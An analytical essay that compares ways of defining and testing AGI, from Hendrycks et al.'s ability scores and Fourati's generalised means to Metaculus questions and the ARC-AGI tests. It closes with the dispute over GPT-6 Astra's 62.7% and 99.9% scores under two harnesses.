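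LeCun may be right that "general" is a misleading word for what people can do. This hardly affects the argument from human failure, which requires only that people have the kind of competence that "AGI" refers to. If "general" has a stricter meaning that excludes people, the argument loses its undisputed example of general intelligence, but so does any other attempt to describe what general intelligence is like.

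Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful things that humans can't. They propose this as a goal for AI research, not as a necessary condition for general intelligence, so it isn't a fault that no person meets it.

### Not acting stupidly in a new environment

Both sides of this dispute accept the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method is best for every possible problem. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. Any first two digits are followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so every rule for predicting the third digit is right for exactly four of the eight, whether the rule is that patterns continue or that they break.

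In *General intelligence test*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from these theorems. Since nothing can perform well in every environment, he defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a *novel* environment. A tester shouldn't announce the test in advance, and may even change the rules midway, so that developers can't build a system just for that test.

One commenter imagined a world where whatever has happened before is less likely to happen again. People might well act stupidly there, and the commenter asked what use a definition was if nothing satisfied it. Another pointed out that someone could notice the pattern and learn to expect the opposite. But people also fail in far more ordinary situations, such as looking for a typo in an HTML file for the first time.

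Armstrong had already said that people are stupid in many domains, and that groups with computers and enough time are much more generally intelligent than individuals. He considers general intelligence a matter of degree, which is a good reason not to disqualify a system for a single stupid act, but how much stupidity is too much remains unclear. He admitted that his criteria were unfair to AI and that he couldn't think of a method good at both accepting general systems and rejecting others.

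A comparison with people would help. Another commenter said that the humans in a Turing test are controls, whose results keep testers from setting silly standards for machines. A tester could likewise put ordinary adults in the new environment and check whether the machine ranks above the bottom tenth of them. Nine in ten of those adults would then pass by definition, even in the world where the past misleads. The tester would still have to find environments equally new to the adults and the machine, which is difficult when the machine has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

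## Lists of abilities and composite scores

A tester can also compare a machine with ordinary adults one ability at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

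The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory places a single common factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning below those. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and divide each into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for discovering an unstated rule from feedback. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

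| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition's website still showed only these two models in August 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about newer systems. Anyone can produce a new score, because the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and graders judge for themselves whether a system can do each task. Without fixed questions, it is harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals.

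### A capable machine with a gap

Suppose a machine does every desk job as well as an educated adult but can't tell which of two notes is higher. Musical judgement is worth 1 point, so the machine scores at most 99% and isn't an AGI under the rule. Yet some well-educated adults are tone-deaf, and a machine with the same abilities as one of them would match a well-educated adult. The 100% rule therefore rejects a system that meets the definition it is supposed to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list.

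Lowering the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. A machine that can't hear but does everything else perfectly scores 90%, and so does a machine that can't store any new memories. The first resembles a deaf adult, whose general intelligence nobody doubts. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the second would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it. No pass mark can separate the two, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

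The machine with no memory storage might still do its work by writing notes and reading them back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. They think it creates a false impression of generality and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

An online critic of the definition replied that the line between an ability and a contortion is arbitrary. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses skill at writing to make up for weak logic. GPT-5 could do this while earning its 57%. The critic also imagined an AI like the creatures in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Each creature is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five thinks as one person. A tester who switched off parts of such an AI to measure the rest would find very little intelligence.

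The critic is right that a system shouldn't lose points just because it uses an unusual method. A tester can find out whether notes can replace memory by giving the machine and its notes several weeks of connected work. If it does as well as a person, the zero for memory storage is no reason to deny that it is general. The pack is less of a problem, because a tester could score it as one system.

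Hendrycks and colleagues would not necessarily call a machine that did all human work an AGI. They have a separate category, "Replacement AI", for an AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they allow that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. Their position is consistent, but Mark Gubrud's original description of AGI was about doing people's work, and by that description they would be rejecting an AGI.

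### Averages and weakest links

Adding up the points treats the abilities as interchangeable, so 10 points for mathematics can make up for 0 for memory. The opposite rule is that a system must do well enough on every ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula called the generalised mean, which covers both rules and everything between them:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

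Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the worst scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the value it approaches there, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product.

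Suppose system A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities, and system B scores 60 on all four. A's geometric mean is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 10, or about 52. Its harmonic mean (p = −1) is 4 divided by (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10), which is 30. Both means are 60 for B.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 70 | 60 |
| p = 0.5 | 62.5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 52 | 60 |
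| p = −1 | 30 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

A passes and B fails if an AGI needs an average of 65, but the results are reversed if it needs at least 50 on every ability.

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. A then scores about 51 and B scores 60. On the same measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (57% in the table above) to 24%.

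The method handles zeros poorly. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number and reports 16%. A replacement a thousand times smaller would give 8%. If GPT-5 instead scored 30% on memory storage, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%. The combined measure depends less on the replacement number because it covers many values of p.

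The results of strict rules also depend on how finely the list is divided. GPT-5 gets 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the scores within this category, the 60% falls to about 1%. The same ability can therefore count as weak but present in one version of the list and missing in another.

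Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. This is very weak evidence, because the benchmark's designers could have raised or lowered that 6% by choosing easier or harder questions. A better argument for a strict rule would show that each ability is indispensable, which seems plausible for memory but not for rhythm.

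### The cost of requiring everything

Suppose a test has ten conditions, and a general system has a 95% chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The test then fails about four in ten general systems, even though each condition alone would fail only one in twenty. For the test to pass 95% of general systems, each condition would need a pass rate of about 99.5%.

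Allowing two failures raises the 60% to about 99%, but it also lets in more systems that aren't general. A narrower system with a 60% chance of meeting each condition would have a 0.6% chance of meeting all ten, but a 17% chance of meeting at least eight.

The 60% figure assumes that the conditions are independent. If the same 5% of general systems failed every condition, 95% would still pass the whole test. If no system failed more than one condition, only 50% would pass. The pass rate therefore depends on whether the abilities of AI systems are correlated.

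*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a common factor in the benchmark scores of language models, using the same method psychologists apply to people. The method finds the weighted total of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models, compared with 40–60% in typical human tests.

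This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor still accounted for 77%.

The "fall" in the title comes from dividing the models by period. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that. But the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. When he instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the factor stayed above 90%.

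He also found that with the common factor removed, most pairs of the five benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models specialise. Some pairs may be evidence of that, but the average isn't. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining strengths and weaknesses must add up to roughly zero. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

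The common factor suggests that 60% is too pessimistic for a list of written tests. It gives less reason for optimism about longer lists, because none of the five benchmarks measures long-term memory or hearing, and GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. A common factor also does not show that any system is general, since the scores of models that were all bad at everything could still have one.

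### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting site, has two well-known questions about AGI that join several conditions with "and". The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single unified system that can do four things, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
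- Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires everyday knowledge.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from what appears on the screen, after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

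*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (May 2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported the business professor Ethan Mollick's opinion that only the Atari game was left by February 2026. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd questions, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The question requires a single system that can do everything, not three, though a more recent model could probably manage all three tests.

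The game is the condition most likely to delay a positive result after most people would already call the system an AGI. Developers have little commercial reason to make a model play it under these rules, so a system that could pass might go untested.

The forecasters' median date has moved later even as AI systems have improved. According to Metaculus, it was 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. By late July it was 23 August 2028. The forecasters are predicting when somebody will meet these four conditions, which may be well after the arrival of a system they would call weakly general.

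The harder question is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a two-hour Turing test. According to the rules quoted by Longterm Wiki, the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine, and both sides can send images and audio. The same system must also have general robotic abilities, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions in many fields very accurately, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. In October 2025, the median forecast was June 2033. In July 2026, it was October 2032.

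The robot is the most likely cause of delay here. A system might satisfy every judge and solve every programming problem years before anyone builds it good enough robotic hands.

The rules, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, don't require a demonstration of all the abilities. A credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the conditions is enough to settle the question, and so is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. These alternatives reduce the risk of rejecting a general system because nobody ran one of the tests, but a developer's statement is not independent evidence.

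A system that isn't an AGI could also meet the conditions. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility of a rigid model that passes but can't create new capabilities for itself. Bettors gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, though the market was tiny and its creator will decide the answer by personal judgement.

### Eight tasks out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides the outcome. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%.

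The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Tasks 7 to 9, which are much harder, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

The bet allows only two failures, so a system must do at least one of those three tasks, each of which is beyond almost every human being. A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that these tasks are "verging on 'super' intelligence", and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same complaint about several items on the list.

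This is not a fault in the bet, since its authors say that the criteria cover intelligence on a par with leading humans as well as AGI. But it becomes a fault if somebody uses the list to show that a machine isn't an AGI. Forrester reports that in September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, Marcus turned the debate to these ten tasks. He had published them well before, so he wasn't inventing new requirements. But he also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", which uses a well-educated adult as its standard and requires no prizewinning work.

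Requiring a system to do everything on a list also favours anyone betting against it. Marcus wrote of his earlier lists in *superhuman agi is not nigh* that some items might get checked off by the end of 2025, "but all of them?" That doubt justifies taking his side of a bet, but it is a poor reason to think that a system which has done most of the items isn't general.

### Grades, and what any general intelligence would need

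"Levels of AGI" (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by level instead of simply classifying them as AGI or not. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The next two levels require performance at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the highest requires performance better than any human's. The grades depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

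According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models at the Emerging level, and no system in use at the time had reached Competent. A level requires only *most* tasks, so one missing ability doesn't disqualify a system, and the tone-deaf machine could be Competent or better. But "most" causes the same problem as in OpenAI's Charter, because the answer depends on how people count tasks. A machine with no long-term memory might pass if the tasks are short. Anyone who needs a yes or no, such as the parties to a contract, also has to choose a level.

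Subhomoy Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* proposes keeping only the conditions that any general intelligence would need. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. A condition stays on the list only if a system without it would fall short of that definition in "some non-trivial class of domains". The condition must also be independent of the others, belong to its own level of description, and have support from at least two research traditions. These criteria reduced 30 candidates to 23.

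Musical judgement might pass the necessity test, because a system without it will do badly at music, which isn't a trivial domain. To exclude it, Bakshi would need to say how large a class of domains has to be. Support from two traditions also doesn't make up for having only one example, because the anthropology, law and economics that Bakshi draws on all study human beings.

Requiring all 23 conditions could also reject most general systems. If a tester judged each condition correctly for 95% of general systems, and the errors were independent, only about 31% of those systems would pass. Bakshi treats the list as provisional and expects some conditions to turn out to be less fundamental or reducible to others.

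Asking whether an AGI needs each ability helps to sort the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that can't keep anything it learns can't acquire new competence, so long-term storage is probably necessary, whether in the system's weights or in a file of notes. Quick reaction times are much less likely to be necessary, because Bakshi's definition allows a system enough time.

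## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

A score on a list of abilities doesn't show how a machine acquired them. A model that learned to solve equations from ten examples gets the same points as one that needed ten million, so a developer with enough data can train for nearly any item on the list. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls this buying skill, and he wanted to measure something that developers couldn't get just by adding data.

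### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. To judge that efficiency, a tester has to take account of three things besides the skill itself:

- *Priors*: what the system knew at the start.
- *Experience*: how much practice it had.
- *Generalisation difficulty*: how far the situations in the test differ from those in practice.

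Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up winning equally often. One started with a library of strategies for similar games and played 10,000 hands. The other started with only the concept of a card and played 50. They are equally skilled, but the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

The definition explains why playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with learning other things. A machine's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates a machine's intelligence only if the task consists of learning many new tasks. Wang makes much the same distinction between skill and intelligence.

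One speaker in the 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* reasonably doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. A retired judge who now learns slowly may still reason brilliantly about the law she knows. Chollet could agree, since he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence.

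### A grid puzzle

Chollet published his definition with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of 1,000 puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three example pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", followed by a new "before" grid. The solver gets three attempts to produce the matching "after" grid, including its size. An attempt fails if even one square is wrong.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. Here is a simpler, invented version with a single row of squares, where R is red and B is blue:

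| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · · | · · · R B · · |
| Example 2 | · B · · · · R | · B R · · · · |
| Test | · R · · · · B | ? |

After the first example, the rule might be "move red three squares to the right" or "move red right until it touches blue". In the second, red moves four squares to the left, which rules out both. The simplest remaining rule is that red moves towards blue until they touch, which gives · · · · · R B.

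To find this rule, a solver has to see coloured squares as objects that can move and touch. Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only "core knowledge" of this kind, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists think people are born with. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Chollet designed most of them by hand because anyone who worked out the program that generated a set of puzzles, such as Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, could solve the whole set.

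### What a pass would show

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program as good at ARC as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. That comes close to saying that passing ARC is enough to show that a program is an AGI, but he called the idea highly speculative and compared it with Allen Newell's disappointed hopes for chess. He didn't claim that only an AGI could solve ARC, or that every AGI would. He also listed as a weakness that nobody had established the test's validity.

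The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run the tests, has been more confident about what a failure shows. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which accompanied the release of data on how people play its newest test, says, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A gap between people and machines on one test can prove that we do not have AGI only if passing that test is necessary for AGI.

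In its post of 3 September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under the test's standard conditions, but that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

### Kamradt's rule

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, gave a broader criterion in *AI's Achilles Heel*, a 2025 Scientific American interview. He said AGI will exist when people can no longer come up with any problem that humans can do and AI cannot. He added that ARC-AGI-1 "does not measure AGI", because it tests learning only within a narrow domain.

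The first half is plausible. If determined people searched for years and found nothing, it would be hard to deny that the machine was general. The second half is much stricter, because a single problem is enough to reject a machine that can do everything else.

The rule also depends on whether "humans can do" refers to one person or a group. Kamradt said that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, while the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct one for every question. If the rule applied to people, the average person would not be generally intelligent, because other people can answer the questions that this person gets wrong.

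People who search for a machine's failures are also likely to find peculiar ones. Robert French proposed asking for ratings of "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name for this purpose. A machine searching for our failures could find tasks that are trivial for it and impossible for us, but we wouldn't conclude that people lack general intelligence. Aguilera Briones similarly worries that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

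Sometimes, though, an odd gap is a symptom of a wider weakness. From 2019 to 2024, language models grew enormously but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test's third version, that these models could only reproduce and blend patterns from their training data. Models that reasoned at length before answering then made rapid progress, and they were also far more useful for programming. The puzzles seem to have detected a weakness that mattered elsewhere, though ARC Prize has an obvious interest in saying so.

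A single gap should therefore count heavily if the machine still fails after as much practice as a person would need, or if it fails at many different kinds of tasks for the same reason, but it should count for little if changing a setting fixes it.

### From puzzles to games

ARC Prize has made each new version harder for machines while trying to keep it manageable for people:

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
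|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with more steps and rules | 135 games without instructions |
| People tested | 3, all with high IQs | Over 400 | Almost 500 |
| Evidence that people can do each task | At least one person solved it | At least two people solved it | At least two of ten people completed it |
| Early machine score | About 20% (2020 competition) | 0% for plain language models | 0.5% |
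| Later machine score | 53.5% (2024 competition) | 24% (2025 competition) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The winner in 2020 tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competitors were training their models further on the examples in each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 made both approaches less effective by combining several rules in one puzzle, and the average time people needed rose from about 30 seconds to 300. In a March 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Kamradt said that even reasoning systems scored only in the single digits at first.

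ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. A player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the machine takes in the game, not on how much it thinks between them. For each completed level, the score is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed that level and *a* is the machine's number. If *h* is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure.

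Soon after launch, ARC Prize changed which human player it compared machines with. In March 2026 it used the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April it was using the median. Suppose the second-best player needed 8 actions and the median player 12. A machine that needed 16 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. The change made the test easier, but it was not a reaction to success, because no machine was anywhere near human performance at the time.

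ARC Prize often says that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments". This means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person would complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. A machine could therefore score well below 100% and still do better than most human testers.

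Machine scores stayed very low for three months and then rose quickly. The best score at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best score on the verified leaderboard on 30 June was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

### Limits announced before and after the passes

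In 2019, long before machines did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet named several of its limits. He warned that its 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that puzzles with a single right answer left no room for testing a hypothesis. He suggested letting the solver experiment and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 follows this suggestion fairly closely, so its designers did not invent a new requirement after a machine had met the old one.

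ARC Prize made a more specific complaint only after reasoning models had improved. It now believes that developers trained models on so many similar puzzles, intentionally or not, that high scores on the first two versions no longer show much ability to adapt. Its evidence includes written reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC puzzles use that color code, but the testers' instructions didn't mention it.

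This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but not that it had seen the answers, because ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles private. Still, practice on many similar puzzles can reduce the insight a model needs to solve new ones, so ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

After Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize described that test's limits too. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Anyone could have seen this from the design in March. ARC Prize also writes that it said clearly at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That makes its caution more credible than if it had decided that games were never a good test only after a machine passed.

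### The two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from the same games but different software. ARC Prize originally said it would use no harness for official scores, only a plain interface and the same short instructions for every model, because it didn't want to reward the people who write harnesses. In one of its experiments, a harness that Duke University researchers built raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

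OpenAI objected in July that the plain interface was making its models lose information. After every action, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 grids.

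By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under two conditions. In what it calls the *Standard harness*, a turn goes like this:

1. The software shows the model the current screen and the notes it has kept.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The software carries out the action and passes on the notes, but not the private reasoning.

The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that a model's own developer designed for it:

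1. The software shows the model the same games and offers the same actions.
2. After each action, the model gets its earlier private reasoning back, in a form that ARC Prize can't read.
3. When the conversation grows too long, the developer's software condenses the older part and play continues. OpenAI calls this *compaction*.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

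| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. In the Standard column, Astra scored twice as much with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort, perhaps because it then had to do its thinking in the notes, which it was allowed to keep. This result fits OpenAI's explanation, but ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so chance may account for some of the difference.

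The Next Web also corrects a comparison that spread widely after the launch, including in its own coverage, which put Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, and Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one. OpenAI had also raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing settings, so much of the apparent gap between the two models came from software.

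### Whether the Standard harness rejects a working system

OpenAI's case resembles the four-step argument against a test. OpenAI had evidence from outside ARC-AGI-3 that GPT-5.6 Sol could learn games. Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Using OpenAI's coding software, it had also beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. Yet Sol could barely play ARC Prize's games. OpenAI then identified two faults that anyone can check, and the score tripled when OpenAI corrected them.

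OpenAI was investigating its own model's low score, so some suspicion is reasonable. But ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirmed that memory makes a large difference. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also finished about 3.7 times faster and used about half as much text with the Provider Adapter.

Chollet's definition also supports OpenAI. He says that intelligence, as he defines it, includes memory, so software that erases a model's thoughts removes part of what he wants to measure. ARC Prize's testing policy is to give people and machines the same procedure as nearly as possible, but the human testers, though they had no notepad, could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next.

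ARC Prize argues that it needs the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under common conditions. If each company supplies its own software, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it has to trust the company about what that reasoning contains. A shared interface reduces both problems.

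Testing models under identical conditions can still favour one over another. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a model trained instead to write everything in visible notes might do better with the Standard harness without being better at learning.

ARC Prize's claim that an AGI *should* pass under these conditions needs a further argument. A flexible mind might notice that its thoughts keep disappearing and write better notes, but nobody has shown that ordinary people could do this well enough to reach 100%. ARC Prize could test this by having people play in relays, with each person making one move and leaving a note for the next. If people scored 60% this way, it would be unreasonable to demand more from a machine with the same handicap.

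### The model or the model with its software

A model can't play without a program that shows it the screen and carries out its moves. Even the Standard harness therefore measures a model together with software, and testers can only choose which software to allow.

According to the company blog Noqta, Chollet would forbid harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that every customer can use, which is a sensible limit. It would exclude the Duke harness, because its authors built it around particular games. It would allow retained reasoning and compaction, since OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products and neither contains advice about games. They also helped Astra across the whole private set, whereas the Duke harness helped Opus 4.6 on one game and not on another.

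The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to somebody who wants to know what Astra can do for its users, and the 62.7% score to somebody comparing models through the same interface. ARC Prize decided to publish both with clear labels, and its testing policy still provided for this in November 2026. The lower score is poor evidence that Astra can't learn such games, because Astra learned them when it had its memory.

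Astra's success at the same games with different software shows only that it is good at the games. To show that the Standard harness rejected an AGI, OpenAI would need independent evidence that Astra is generally intelligent.

### Whether Astra is an AGI

The claims that Astra is an AGI came from two people in the industry, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and, more tentatively, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kamradt, whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement, said only that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

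OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by paid work, and a score on puzzle games is weak evidence of how well a system does that work. The games alone therefore can't justify Brockman's claim under his own company's definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted on 28 October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks.

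ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it met the efficiency part of the definition for these games. It hasn't shown that it can learn every skill a human can this efficiently.

Even for these games, the comparison leaves out much of what Chollet's definition counts. The score doesn't account for what a model learned in training, so a model that had practised on millions of similar games would look as efficient as one that had never seen any. It doesn't account for cost either. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work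 on the ARC tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) was impressed but unconvinced. He welcomed ARC Prize's finding that Astra builds compact symbolic models of each game, an approach he had promoted for years. But he asked how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are hard to check. Reliability on such tasks is a different criterion from the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, since a system might do well on those ten and still be unreliable elsewhere.

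Kamradt's rule is a bigger problem for ARC Prize than for Marcus, because ARC Prize is considering tests of "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation" for its next benchmarks. Most people have never improved their own brains or made an important discovery, so failing such tests would not show that a machine cannot do something people ordinarily can. To deny under the rule that Astra is an AGI, ARC Prize has to find a task that ordinary people can learn and Astra, with its memory intact, cannot. Marcus expects such tasks to be common, and anyone with access to Astra can check whether he is right.
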